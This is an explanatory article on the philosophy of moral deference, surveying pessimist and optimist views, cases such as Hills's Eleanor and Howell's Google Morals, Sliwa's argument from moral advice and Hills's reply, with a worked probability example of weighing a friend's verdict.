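# The moral advice argument and other counterexamples to pessimism about moral deference

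## Moral deference, pessimism and optimism

Moral deference means believing a moral claim, or acting on it, because someone else says it is true and not because one grasps the reasons for it. For example, someone defers if they give up meat because a trusted friend says eating it is wrong, but could not explain why. The topic belongs to moral epistemology, which studies how people can know right from wrong. Most of the writing on moral deference dates from the last twenty-five years, but discomfort with it is older. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, associates this discomfort with Immanuel Kant, who held that the moral law must be "self-given", and points out that Bernard Williams, who was not a Kantian, found the idea of trusting moral testimony ridiculous.

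Pessimists about moral deference think there is something wrong, or at least regrettable, about a mature adult deferring to others on moral questions. Optimists think moral deference is not in itself a problem and is sometimes good or even required. Stated this loosely, the two views barely conflict, and much of the dispute depends on what each side means.

### Testimony and deference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the basic form of testimony as a speaker's saying, telling or asserting something, where asserting a claim means putting it forward as true. A passer-by who says that the station is on the left gives testimony in this philosophical sense. Moral testimony is the same act with a moral claim as its content, such as "it is wrong to eat animals" or "you ought to tell your sister".

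*What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* (Matheson 2017) defines deferring to someone about a claim as coming to believe it merely because you discover that they believe it. Someone who only hears testimony has not yet deferred to it. People defer constantly, and nobody minds when they take a botanist's word that a tree is an elm or a chemist's word for the structure of glucose.

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, adds that deference concerns what sustains a belief as well as what starts it. Suppose a friend tells you that a certain war is unjust and explains why, and you come to see this for yourself. Her word prompted your belief but no longer sustains it, so you are not deferring. A remark by Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, suggests testing for deference by considering what would happen if the friend changed her mind.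 You need not change yours if you see the reasons, but if you were deferring, your belief would lose its only support.

### Pure and impure deference

Some deference on moral questions is impure, meaning that the person is really deferring about something else. Davia and Palmira (2015), in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, describe a man who has promised his mother never to use ethnic slurs. He comes across the word "boche", an old insult for Germans, and relies on a friend to tell him whether it is a slur. He already held his moral view, and she supplies a fact about a word. *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's podcast, includes another example from their guest, a Princeton philosopher influential in this debate. A student hears a history professor say that one particular Nazi was the worst of all, and writes it down. The claim is moral, but the student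 is trusting the professor's knowledge of what the man did.

The debate is about pure moral deference, in which someone defers to another person on the moral question itself, and not simply because that person is better informed about the non-moral facts. In McGrath's example, two people know the same facts about factory farming and what animals can feel. One of them thinks eating meat is fine, or is undecided. The other tells him that it is immoral, and he adopts her view, treating her as a better judge of moral questions than he is.

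The line is blurrier than it looks, though. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, observes that a purely moral sentence can convey non-moral information. If you and a friend both think that eating fish is wrong provided that fish feel pain, and she knows the biology, then her saying "eating fish is wrong" gives you evidence that fish feel pain, from which you can conclude for yourself that eating them is wrong.

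Philosophers also use "pure" differently. As Davia and Palmira read her, McGrath reserves the word for cases in which the two people are also equally free from bias, tiredness and drunkenness. They imagine a teacher, worn down by a disruptive student, who fears that he will mark the student's paper too harshly and gives the grade a colleague suggests. His deference is impure by McGrath's standard but would be pure by Fileva's, on which only a gap in non-moral information makes deference impure. The difference matters because people often ask for moral advice when they distrust their own judgment.

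Pure cases also differ in depth. Howell imagines asking a priest whether to lie to your parents when they want to know if they were good parents. You already believe in honesty and in honouring your parents, and you want the priest to work out which prevails. Howell calls this derivative deference, because the answer still comes from your own values. In foundational deference, you go to the priest to learn what to value. Howell finds the foundational kind the most troubling, and he sees no evident problem in deferring about empirical facts.

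### Eleanor and Google Morals

Alison Hills published the best-known example in 2009. Eleanor likes meat and has always eaten it, but she has lately noticed that doing so raises moral questions. She asks a friend about them without thinking them through herself, and the friend says that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor comes to believe this because she knows the friend is usually reliable.

Sliwa (2012) finds Eleanor's behaviour disturbing, even though *In defense of moral testimony* argues that moral testimony is innocent. Lewis (2019), who takes the opposing side in *A defense of the very idea of moral deference pessimism*, reports that many find it off-putting. Yet Eleanor makes no obvious mistake. She isn't rushed into an answer, her friend has a good record, and her resulting belief may well be true. If something has gone wrong, it seems to lie in how she came by the belief.

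Howell's case replaces the friend with software. He relies on Google Maps to get around New York and to find a tofu bánh mì when he wants one, and he sees nothing wrong with this. Now suppose that Google releases Google Morals, an app that answers moral questions. You could ask it whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the suffering of the animal, or whether to push a man onto the trolley tracks to save five others. Relying on this app seems like a bad idea to Howell and, he thinks, to many others.

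The reaction persists despite several attempts to explain it away. Howell still has it when he assumes that moral questions have objective answers and that many people know them, so the trouble cannot just be that there are no moral facts for the app to get right. The reaction also arises when no company or other person is involved. A man with amnesia who discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should probably take his former self's word for it. But if a man with "moral amnesia" discovers that he used to believe abortion was wrong, it seems odd for him simply to adopt the belief again.

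### The No Testimony principle

Sliwa states the apparent lesson of such cases as a principle, No Testimony, which she then sets out to refute. According to this principle, something is wrong when a mature moral agent relies on testimony for her moral beliefs, even if she knows that her source is reliable and trustworthy. Each qualification rules out an uninteresting way for deference to go wrong.

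The agent has to be mature because children are supposed to take their parents' word on right and wrong. Howell thinks they must do so to become moral agents at all. Some adults are in a similar position, and he says a sociopath should often defer. Hills herself demands that people think for themselves only after they have grown up and are able to do so.

The source has to be reliable because believing an unreliable one is a mistake on any subject. We would learn nothing about morality from a principle that covered only unreliable sources.

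The agent also has to know that the source is reliable. Someone who picks a moral adviser out of the phone book and happens to find an excellent one has been lucky, and we would criticise the same carelessness in someone choosing a surgeon.

With all three in place, the principle implies that something is wrong with a hearer who would be beyond reproach on an ordinary factual question. It has no exceptions, even for urgent questions, trivial ones, or friends helping friends. One clear case in which a mature person knowingly trusts a reliable source on a moral matter, and nothing is wrong, would therefore refute it.

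Lewis adopts a slightly broader version and separates it from a second claim that pessimists usually make, which is that we are averse to these cases because the deference is about morality. A person can accept either claim without the other. For example, moral deference might be wrong even if our unease about Eleanor has a different cause.

### What "wrong" might mean

Lewis notes that writers often leave the word "wrong" unexplained. The other adjectives they use do not help much. Sreenivasan (2015) lists some of these in *A plea for moral deference*, including "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy".

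The fault may be epistemic, meaning that the belief is defective as an attempt to get at the truth. Perhaps there are no moral experts, or nobody can tell who they are, so people who defer do not gain knowledge. The fault may instead be moral, in which case Eleanor may well gain knowledge from her friend but ought not to get it that way. In 2007, Robert Hopkins drew a closely related distinction between pessimists who think that testimony cannot make moral knowledge available and those who think that it can, but that using it is unacceptable.

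A good way to reach the truth could still be the wrong one to use. Fileva gives the example of a journal reviewer who learns that a second reviewer is in an even better position to judge the manuscript. Copying the second reviewer's verdict might well be the best way to get the right answer, but it would generally be inappropriate. Fileva thinks that the moral reading of pessimism is both more common and more plausible, since a deferrer does not need a certified expert, only somebody she can justifiably regard as more reliable than herself.

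The charge can also vary in strength. Suppose you have promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, and that morning your father falls ill. All things considered, meaning after weighing every reason on each side, you should break the promise and go to the hospital. But the promise still counts, so you owe your friend a phone call, and if your father is fine by noon you should probably go and carry boxes. The promise gave you a pro tanto reason, one that counts in favour of something to some extent and that other reasons can outweigh. Philosophers call a circumstance that outweighs or cancels a reason, such as your father's illness, a defeater.

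Lewis thinks pessimism is most charitably read as a pro tanto claim. On that reading, a pessimist can agree that a person with ten minutes to decide and a wise friend on the phone ought to defer, while insisting that something counts against it. Howell allows for an even milder view, on which deference is merely sub-optimal because it would have been better to reach the same knowledge without it, even if the risk of acting wrongly almost always outweighs that loss.

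If pessimism is the claim that mature adults should never defer on moral matters, all things considered, a single case in which someone should defer refutes it. The pro tanto claim is that something always counts against deferring. Refuting it requires a case in which nothing does, which is much harder to establish.

### The asymmetry thesis and the puzzle for realism

Most pessimists hold that moral deference is bad and that it is more problematic than deference on ordinary factual matters. The second claim is the asymmetry thesis. McGrath illustrates it with two cases of a husband deferring to his wife, only the second of which troubles us. In the first, he turns left, against his own instincts, because she has the better sense of direction. In the second, he tells people that he is a vegetarian, and when they ask why, he says that eating meat seems fine to him but his wife told him it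 is immoral.

Howell claims only that moral deference is worse than factual deference, other things being equal, not that moral deference is always wrong and factual deference always fine. Some factual deference looks silly, as when two people stand at the same window and one asks the other what the weather is like. Matheson thinks that deferring on whether God exists is problematic in just the way moral deference is. Taking someone's word that a painting is beautiful raises similar doubts. Hills therefore prefers not to base the puzzle on a contrast between moral and non-moral testimony, and asks instead how it could be wrong to trust someone when doing so would give you knowledge.

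McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, turned the asymmetry into a problem for moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts and that these do not depend on what anyone believes or prefers. Geographical facts are also independent in this way. Tartu is in Estonia whatever people think, and because some people know more geography than others, it makes sense to ask them. If there are also moral facts, many of them discoverable but not obvious, then some people should be better placed to discover them, and deferring to those people should seem no odder than asking where Tartu is. But it does. A relativist, who thinks that moral truth varies with each person's values, can explain this easily, and so can an emotivist, who thinks that moral judgments express feelings, because on both views there is no shared fact to defer about. So the oddity looks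 like evidence against realism. McGrath favours one way out but does not claim to have solved the puzzle. Davia and Palmira argue that it threatens any view on which the answer to a moral question does not depend on whom you ask, not only realism. Sliwa adds that sophisticated anti-realists such as Allan Gibbard, who explicitly lets people take moral norms from one another, have no easy explanation of the asymmetry either.

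### Who is on which side

Lewis credits Hopkins's 2007 article with introducing the word "pessimist" to this debate. He counts Philip Nickel, Julia Driver, Hopkins, McGrath, Hills and Roger Crisp as pessimists. They disagree about what a deferrer lacks, but the most popular answer is moral understanding. The main optimists are Karen Jones, Sliwa, David Enoch, Eric Wiland and P. J. McShane.

The labels "pessimist" and "optimist" fit some of these people badly. In the interview with Pierson and Gibert, McGrath agreed that moral deference is in principle no more problematic than deferring to a physicist, and said that it can yield knowledge in the same way. She worries instead about how anyone could identify the moral experts. That makes her an unusual pessimist, and the episode closes with a segment on why talk of optimism and pessimism is misguided. Howell is also hard to place. He thinks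 that people who need to defer should often do so, but that this need shows something less than ideal about them.

Optimists can also accept that Eleanor's case looks bad. Jones and Schroeter (2014), who defend learning about moral reasons at second hand, concede that it is fairly easy to make people feel the asymmetry when the claim is simply that something is wrong. Jones (1999) argued only that a person ought to trust others' moral judgment in some particular situations. Sliwa goes much further and holds that there is no asymmetry to explain, because moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind.

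## The argument from moral advice

Sliwa's defence of moral testimony begins by objecting to examples like Eleanor's, which make relying on it look like the habit of a few odd people. Nearly everyone asks for moral advice and takes it, usually for good reasons. If taking moral advice is a way of relying on moral testimony, then such reliance is common, and the claim that something is always wrong with it must also hold in ordinary cases, such as phoning a friend for advice about a family row.

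### Four cases of asking a friend

In the case called Wedding, Tom and Sara are planning to marry, and both families have offered money. Sara's family, which is less wealthy, has offered less than half of the cost. The couple can't settle whether it would be fair to ask Tom's family for a larger contribution, since that would mean asking more of his parents than of hers. They decide to ask a friend whose judgment they trust.

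In Trip, a journalist called Anna is about to leave for a conflict zone and has to decide what to tell her family. If she tells them where she is going and why, they will be extremely worried. If she dodges their questions, she may be lying to them. She goes back and forth but cannot work out the right thing to do, so she turns to a friend she trusts.

In Friends, Susan's friends have been playing pranks on a new girl in her class. They insist that they are only teasing. Susan thinks she ought to step in if they are bullying the girl, but she isn't sure that it is bullying, and she doesn't want to get her friends into trouble. She asks a friend for advice.

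In Rude, another Anna wants to be polite but cannot always tell whether her tone of voice or an email she is writing is rude. Whenever she is unsure, she relies on a friend's judgment. Sliwa treats this as a case about a social norm and uses it as a model for moral cases.

Sliwa finds nothing wrong or disturbing in any of these cases, and few readers will disagree. Even Hills thinks it is all right to take moral advice, provided that the person critically assesses it, though she regards that as different from deferring.

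Wedding, Trip and Friends, however, all end when somebody decides to ask a friend, and nobody objects to asking. They don't include the friend's answer or what the person does with it. Rude is the only story in which someone regularly takes her friend's word, and it is about etiquette. Sliwa assumes in her discussion that the agents go on to rely on the friend's verdict. So the cases to judge are those in which the friend says "yes, that would be fair" and Tom and Sara believe her.

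Friends is a weaker counterexample than Wedding and Trip. The No Testimony principle covers only mature moral agents, and Susan may well be a schoolgirl, since she and the new girl are in the same class.

### The argument step by step

Applied to the completed version of Wedding, the argument runs as follows.

1. Nothing is wrong with Tom and Sara's relying on their friend's advice.
2. In relying on it, they accept a moral belief because their friend says so.
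3. Tom and Sara are mature moral agents, and they know that their friend is reliable.
4. If No Testimony is true, something is wrong whenever a mature moral agent accepts a moral belief on someone's word, even the word of someone she knows to be reliable.
5. So No Testimony is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any doubts must be about whether the premises are true. An argument about Anna the journalist would have the same form.

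Premise 1 has to be read strictly. A pro tanto pessimist can agree that Tom and Sara act sensibly overall by taking their friend's word, so the argument needs a case in which nothing counts against deferring. Our first reaction to Wedding may not be fine-grained enough to show that it is such a case, and pessimists have raised this objection.

Trusting a friend's judgment is not the same as knowing that it is good, so premise 3 may be less modest than it looks. Sliwa thinks people can easily get the evidence they need. You may have seen your friend judge well before and know that she has thought about the kind of problem you face. Somebody whose judgment you trust may have recommended her, or you may have asked her some related questions and found her answers reasonable. In *A plea for moral deference*, Sreenivasan suggests looking at easy cases. Anyone who has the concept of kindness can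 recognise a plainly kind act, and so can notice that one acquaintance performs such acts far more dependably than others do. He argues that it is then reasonable to trust her about harder questions of kindness too. Hills agrees that the adviser only has to be right about the question at hand, not about every moral question.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. If Tom and Sara use what their friend says only to help them work out the answer themselves, they are not deferring, and the case is irrelevant to No Testimony.

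### The weak and strong versions

No Testimony allows no exceptions, so it is false if nothing is wrong with Tom and Sara's taking their friend's word about what is fair, even if every other instance of moral deference has been objectionable. This weak version of the argument establishes only that some moral deference is faultless.

Sliwa draws the stronger conclusion that there is no general problem about moral testimony, which means that when an instance of it goes wrong, the fault never lies in its being moral testimony. The five steps do not establish this. Advice cases can show that moral deference is not always wrong without showing why it is wrong in other cases. For example, deferring about a wedding bill could be harmless while deferring about abortion is wrong because of the kind of moral question it is. The stronger conclusion needs the further premise that the advice cases do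 not differ from other cases of moral deference in any way that affects whether deferring is wrong.

This extra premise is risky for an optimist because a pessimist can accept it and argue that Eleanor does something wrong, that her case is no different from Tom and Sara's in any way that matters, and that they therefore do something wrong too. To block this argument, Sliwa has to find some other source for the problem in Eleanor's case, so she offers a diagnosis of the bad cases. The weak version doesn't need a diagnosis because it requires only a single unproblematic case.

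### Why take someone else's word?

The intuition that Wedding is fine would be weak support for the argument on its own, so Sliwa also explains why a sensible person would rely on someone else's moral judgment. Such a person might, for example, suspect that her own judgment is biased.

Working out what is right often requires setting aside your own interests, and it is hard to tell whether you have done so. Tom and Sara will have to cover any shortfall from their own limited funds or have a cheaper wedding, so it suits them to conclude that asking Tom's parents for more would be fair. They may know this and still be unable to tell how much it has biased their thinking.

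People tend to excuse their friends, and they can't simply correct for this bias. Susan could try to judge her friends more harshly, but she doesn't know how much more harshly, and she might end up treating harmless jokes as cruelty. Someone who isn't friends with the pranksters doesn't have to make this correction. Sliwa says that asking for advice is the best Susan can do in these circumstances.

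Pessimists can concede this point and keep most of their view. Hills reports widespread agreement that some adults may trust moral testimony if they have good reason to think their own judgments too biased or flawed. No Testimony, as Sliwa words it, makes no exception for such people, so her biased agents do count against it. But a pessimist could add the exception and keep the rest of the principle. Moreover, a case in which one party is biased is not a case of pure moral deference in McGrath's strict sense of "pure".

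Sliwa's other explanation is harder to isolate in this way. Sometimes a person has no particular bias, but someone else is better at telling whether a moral norm applies. Sliwa thinks this is largely a practical skill, which people have to different degrees. In Rude, Anna has the concept of rudeness and cares about it, but two emails can look much the same to her when her friend finds one clearly more polite. The friend isn't just better at predicting who will take offence, because a rude email is one that the recipient would reasonably be offended by, and a thin-skinned recipient might take offence at a civil one.

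Sliwa compares the skill to reading X-rays. A beginner sees white blotches. After looking at many images, she can distinguish blotches that are evidence of disease from artifacts, and with more practice she gets better at the hard cases. Perhaps people learn to recognise unfair treatment in a similar way, by encountering a lot of it. People's lives differ, so they get practice with different kinds of cases. Someone with many siblings may be more alert to unfairness than an only child. A student from a minority group may be better than her white classmates at telling whether a joke is racist or merely distasteful, and the classmates may want to take her word for it even though they are just as convinced that racism is wrong. Sliwa adds that background does not guarantee good judgment, and that a woman may see sexism in remarks where there is none.

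Other philosophers, on both sides, hold views that fit this picture. *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons* (Jones and Schroeter 2014) describes moral competence as a patchwork. A person who has thought hard about justice in public life may wrongly assume that she also understands justice within a family. Hills grants that acting well depends partly on know-how, such as knowing how to be kind without being patronising. Sreenivasan argues that children should defer to their elders because their elders have learned more about morality, and that it is hard to believe this difference vanishes on the day a child legally becomes an adult.

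If people's moral skill varies from one subject to another, almost everyone is a worse judge than some acquaintance about something. A pessimist who made an exception for all such people would keep very little of the view. This makes discernment the more important of Sliwa's two reasons, although the example Rude supports it less than it might seem to. What counts as rude depends heavily on local convention, and a friend might know the conventions better just as she might know the bus routes better. Sliwa claims only that moral norms plausibly work similarly. The racist joke example is more persuasive because the disputed judgment there is a moral one.

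She also thinks that relying on advice can make a person need it less. A trainee who asks an experienced supervisor about the difficult X-rays gradually learns to read them, and Anna may get better at spotting rudeness by trusting her friend. So advice helps people do the right thing at the time, gives them the benefit of someone else's better judgment, and may improve their own.

Finally, Sliwa compares moral advice to medical advice. A doctor asks a colleague to help her diagnose a patient from an X-ray. The patient may be her friend, so she badly wants the X-ray to be normal. She may have had little practice with this kind of image, or she may be overworked and short of sleep. In each case she can accept the diagnosis on her colleague's word without doing anything wrong, because she takes him to be more reliable than she is at that moment. Her reasons closely match those of Tom, Sara and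 Susan. A pessimist then has to explain why the same reasons fully justify the doctor's deference but leave something wrong with deference on a moral question.

### Do they only want to know how people will react?

One could resist premise 2 by saying that the agents are not asking for moral information. Perhaps Tom and Sara only want to know how Tom's parents would take the request. If their friend replies "Don't do this, Tom's parents will be upset", they can take her word about the parents' feelings and draw the moral conclusion themselves. That would be impure deference, which pessimists do not object to.

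Sliwa accepts that some requests for moral advice are like this. She answers by changing the cases so that the agents already know the psychological facts and still don't know what to do.

| Case | What the agents already know | What they still cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding | Tom's parents would be happy to pay more | Whether it would be reasonable to ask them |
| Trip | Anna's family will be terribly upset if she keeps quiet, and will accuse her of lying if they find out | Whether the accusation would be justified |
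| Friends | How the pranks affect the new girl | Whether they amount to bullying or only teasing |

The uncertainty in the right-hand column is familiar. People often know exactly how their relatives will react and still wonder who would be in the right. So the agents can be asking the friend a moral question and getting a moral answer.

Dowding (2023), in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*, is not persuaded that anyone in these stories defers, and he denies that the agents accept the friend's verdict simply because she is better placed to reach it. He argues that they partly want factual information, such as how much anxiety the journalist would cause by being honest. To him, they also seem to have tentatively made up their minds already and to be looking for confirmation or for considerations they have missed. People ask for moral advice for many reasons, including moral support and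 help in sticking to a hard decision. In the end, he says, the agents find their own reasons for what they do.

A lot of advice-taking surely is like that. But Dowding does not discuss the versions of the cases in which the agents know how everyone will react, and his suggestion that they have more or less decided is hard to square with Anna, who goes back and forth because she can't decide. His criticism is stronger against the claim that moral deference is common. If people who ask for advice mostly want facts, reassurance or a sounding board, then the popularity of advice is poor evidence that they often defer. Fletcher goes further and calls deference that rests solely on someone's purely moral testimony extremely rare. This doesn't affect the weak version of the argument, which needs only one innocent case, but it does make it somewhat less reassuring to say that we all defer.

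Fletcher also gives a reason to be careful with our intuitions about such cases. In an example from Philip Nickel, a man's friend asks him for a loan to pay the rent, but the man fears that the money will let his friend put off a crisis in which he might face his addiction to heroin and alcohol. The man asks his mother, who says he should promise to lend the money once his friend has got his life together. Nickel meant the case to show that deference is troubling. Fletcher finds it easy to see nothing wrong with the son's deference, because the son presumably shares his mother's views about what matters here. He can therefore treat her verdict as evidence of her view on a factual question, namely how likely the friend is to give up his habit if he gets the money.

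Readers of Wedding may be doing something similar without noticing. They may picture the friend as someone who has planned a wedding or knows Tom's parents well, and approve of the couple's trust for that reason. Sliwa's added details rule out much of this, and the couple's trust still seems innocent to common sense once the facts are fixed. But the details also make the case a little less like everyday life, and the argument was attractive because it appealed to everyday life.

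### Applying a norm and accepting a new one

Sliwa herself raises another worry in a footnote. Susan already believes that bullying is wrong, Anna already believes that she shouldn't lie to her family, and Tom and Sara already care about being fair. Each of them learns at most whether a norm they already accept applies to their case. Perhaps that is harmless, and moral deference is a problem only when people adopt a new norm on someone's say-so.

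The wording of the cases adds to the worry. "Fair", "lie" and "bullying" are thick terms, which both describe and evaluate an action. "Right" and "wrong" are thin terms, which evaluate an action but describe very little about it. According to Jones and Schroeter, deference seems less problematic when thick terms are involved. Believing on someone's word that an action is wrong because it is unjust seems less objectionable than believing on her word merely that it is wrong. Fletcher leaves thick terms out of his account of the puzzle because philosophers disagree about how far their moral and descriptive meanings can be separated. Eleanor learns that eating meat is "wrong", a thin term, whereas Susan learns that the pranks are "bullying", a thick one. A pessimist could say that this difference explains why Eleanor's case bothers us and Susan's doesn't.

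Sreenivasan uses an example, Country Cousin, to test how much this matters. A poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview and asks to stay for a few days. His host has a tiny apartment, a family and a baby. The host could put the cousin on the floor, strain his budget to pay for a modest hotel, or find him a couch at a friend's larger place, though the cousin might then feel palmed off. The host has no idea whether generosity requires the hotel, so he asks Gina, whom he knows to be a model of generosity. She tells him that a hotel would be excessive, that the couch is fine, and that he can offer the floor as well and let his cousin choose. He believes her because she is reliable, but never grasps why she is right.

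Sreenivasan sees nothing objectionable in this, and he explains why a competent adult might need such help. Some applications of a virtue term are so clear that people use them to teach it. Everyone who has the concept of kindness knows that it is kind to help an old lady across the street. Other applications are unclear, and a person who is unsure about them is asking how to extend the concept from central cases, on which everybody agrees, to neighbouring ones. Sreenivasan thinks that taking Gina's word about this is still moral deference, but of a less radical sort, because she and the host share an outlook and differ only in how well they can apply it.

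Eric Wiland, another optimist, thinks deference is innocent in a different set of cases, those that require weighing moral considerations against one another. As Sreenivasan reports his view, experts are useful for this harder job, but judgments about what gratitude or compassion requires are self-evident, so only a "moral idiot" would need help with them. Sreenivasan replies that many judgments about a single virtue are not self-evident. Country Cousin supports his reply, since the host can wonder about the hotel without being a moral idiot.

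Sliwa has two answers to the worry about new norms. She agrees that it is often a mistake to adopt a norm on testimony. For example, someone would not be justified in accepting consequentialism, the view that the right action is always the one with the best results, merely because a friend said it was true. But she thinks this is because the question is controversial, and she would say the same about a disputed question in any other field. She also doubts that there is a sharp line between learning how to apply a norm and coming to accept it.

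Her own Wedding case illustrates that doubt well, though she doesn't use it that way. Tom and Sara accept that they should treat their families fairly, but this leaves open whether fairness means asking both families for the same amount or asking each for what it can afford. If their friend tells them that it depends on what each family can afford, she has told them something about what fairness is, and it will affect how they split restaurant bills and holiday costs from then on. One could describe them as applying the old norm better or as having acquired a new, more specific one, and neither description is obviously wrong.

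Sliwa's later paper *Changing Minds and Hearts* describes advice that does more than report that a concept applies. A woman who has left a consulting job to look after two toddlers feels exhausted, resents her husband's demands for attention, and feels guilty about resenting them. A friend remarks that the woman works all day too. Sliwa argues that the woman gains more than a new label for her days, because she starts to notice different things about them and her guilt gives way to a sense that her husband takes her for granted. Such advice can plainly affect more than a single application of a norm, but it is less clear that the example counts against No Testimony. The woman answers "yes, that's it!", which suggests that by then she sees the point for herself.

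So the worry about new norms limits the argument without defeating it. No Testimony is about moral beliefs of every kind, including "that would be fair" and "this is bullying". If Tom and Sara may innocently take their friend's word that their request is fair, the principle is false, whether or not they have learned a new norm. The strong version of the argument is more vulnerable to this worry, because none of the four cases involves a person who learns from someone else what to value. Howell calls that kind of deference foundational and finds it the most troubling. A pessimist can give up No Testimony and still hold the narrower claim that something is wrong with foundational deference.

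That narrower claim may not cover Eleanor, because Hills doesn't say which moral norms she accepts. Eleanor might already believe that it is wrong to make animals suffer for a pleasant meal, and be unsure only whether her own dinners involve this. If so, she is in much the same position as Susan, who is against bullying and wants to know whether a particular case counts as bullying. A pessimist who thinks that Eleanor goes wrong even then will need to find some other difference between the two.

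## The difference between taking advice and deferring

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the article that introduced Eleanor, Hills draws another distinction, between two ways of responding to a moral claim. Someone who trusts moral testimony satisfies herself that the speaker is reliable and then believes what she hears, without looking for the reasons or using her own judgment on the question. Someone who takes moral advice scrutinises what she hears, decides whether to accept it on its merits, and lets it guide her own reflection.

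If Hills is right, innocent advice-taking shows nothing about deference. Unlike Eleanor, Tom and Sara would hear their friend's opinion, think about whether families should contribute according to their means, and then agree with their friend or not. Premise 2 of the advice argument, that the couple accept a moral belief because their friend says so, would therefore be false.

Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, illustrates the scrutiny she has in mind with a conversation about tax. Someone tells you how many millions a 1% rise in sales tax would raise. You might check that she knows about tax and has thought about the matter, and if so you should believe her. Then she says that raising sales tax is morally wrong. Hills thinks you should ask the speaker why, so that you get an explanation you can follow and then accept or reject. You aren't ignoring her, but you aren't trusting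 her either. In her 2013 article, Hills adds that a virtuous person will rarely trust a bare moral verdict but will happily talk through moral problems, because this exercises her moral understanding, her grasp of why things are right or wrong.

### Sliwa's answer

Sliwa replies that further reflection may be what a person should avoid. Tom and Sara asked a friend because they feared that self-interest was distorting their thinking. Suppose the friend tells them that it would be unfair to ask his parents for more. If they reconsider the question to decide whether she is right, they still want the money and may well find a reason to dismiss her answer. It is also unclear how reflection would help someone who lacks discernment. Anna, who can't tell that her email is rude, is unlikely to find out by rereading it. Sliwa thinks advice is useful in these cases because it ends reflection.

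Hills can accept much of this, since she already makes an exception for people whose judgment is too biased to rely on. In 2013 she compared them to people who drink too much. A temperate person has one glass of wine and stops, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't try to copy her. Similarly, some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do, and then do as they are told. But if Tom and Sara are such people, Hills can't reply that they are only taking advice. She would have to say that their deference is justified but less than ideal.

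Sliwa also denies that scrutiny separates advice from testimony, since ordinary testimony calls for scrutiny too. Suppose a doctor you know to be reliable tells you to cure your headache with a spoonful of cyanide. It would be irrational simply to believe him, because his word is only one piece of evidence and you have other evidence about cyanide. Even when you have no other evidence, the speaker may be tired, joking or trying to get rid of you, and asking "What makes you think so?" is an easy way to check.

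The cyanide example shows that "simply believing" is a poor description of how sensible people treat testimony, but it is a weaker objection to the distinction between taking advice and deferring. Hills agrees that testimony is only one piece of evidence, which other evidence can outweigh. But the patient's scrutiny differs from the kind she asks for in moral matters. He compares the doctor's verdict with what he already knows and checks that the doctor is sober. If the doctor then recommends aspirin, the patient can take it without knowing how it works. Hills wants a person who takes moral advice to understand the reasons well enough to judge by them. So a person can check testimony carefully and still defer, but it doesn't follow that everyone who takes advice defers.

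Finally, Sliwa classifies advice as testimony about practical questions, such as whether you ought to do something or how to do it well. She notes that advisers often sound less authoritative than witnesses because they begin with phrases like "Here's what I think". This part of the dispute is largely about words, since Sliwa defines advice by its topic while Hills defines taking advice by what the hearer does. A remark can therefore be advice in Sliwa's sense whether or not the hearer defers to it. "You shouldn't ask his parents for more" is advice in this sense, and so is what Eleanor's friend tells her, since whether to eat meat is a practical question.

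Sliwa is more persuasive when she points out that many cases fall between taking advice and deferring. Some people ask a friend because they need to stop dithering, others because they want help thinking, and people want different amounts of help.

### Weighing a friend's verdict against your own

One way to scrutinise a friend's verdict is to weigh it against your own. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much difference this makes.

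Suppose an act is either permissible or wrong, and before anyone has thought about it the two are equally likely. You judge such questions correctly 60% of the time, and you conclude that the act is permissible. Your friend judges them correctly 90% of the time, and she says that it is wrong. Assume that each of you is as accurate about permissible acts as about wrong ones, and that your errors are independent, so she is no more likely to be mistaken when you are.

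If the act is wrong, then you were mistaken and she was right, and the probability of that pair of verdicts is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the act is permissible, you were right and she was mistaken, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Given the verdicts you actually have, the probability that the act is wrong is

0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.06) ≈ 0.86.

If you had ignored your own opinion and deferred completely, you would have been 90% confident that it was wrong. Weighing both opinions lowers your confidence by about four percentage points, but you still reach your friend's answer. If your own judgment is no better than chance, the two probabilities are 0.45 and 0.05, and the result is 90%, the same as with full deference. Tom and Sara would be in this position if self-interest made them answer "fair" whether or not the request was fair.

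The same arithmetic shows how reflection can bring a bias back. Suppose you think about the question again, conclude once more that the act is permissible, and count this as new evidence as good as the first. Your confidence that the act is wrong falls from 86% to 80%. Once you have reached the same conclusion six times, it is down to 44%, and you are back to your original opinion. The mistake is to treat the rounds of thinking as independent, when the same bias may have affected them all.

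Someone who weighs the two verdicts is reasoning, but she is still deferring to her friend. Her own judgment was that the act is permissible, and only her friend's word makes her think otherwise. If the friend withdrew it, she would go back to being 60% confident that the act is permissible.

Hills would not count this as taking advice. She holds that moral judgments should not respond to a bare moral verdict, even as one piece of evidence among others. She says that if you can properly make up your own mind about a moral question, someone's say-so is "the wrong kind of reason" for answering it one way or the other, even if that person is reliable. This is a demanding view for anyone who cares about getting the answer right. It implies that your friend in the example should not move you until she offers an argument, even though you know that she is right nine times out of ten and you are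 right six.

### What the belief rests on

Suppose instead that you had both concluded the act was wrong. The same calculation now gives about 93%. Your friend's opinion hasn't changed your verdict, but it may still matter whether you were deferring, because people can hold the same moral belief with equal confidence on different grounds.

In *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement*, Fritz describes a man who already believes that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong and meets a professional ethicist who agrees. He is so dazzled by her sophistication that he loses track of his own reasons. His belief stays the same, but he now holds it only because she does, which makes it deference.

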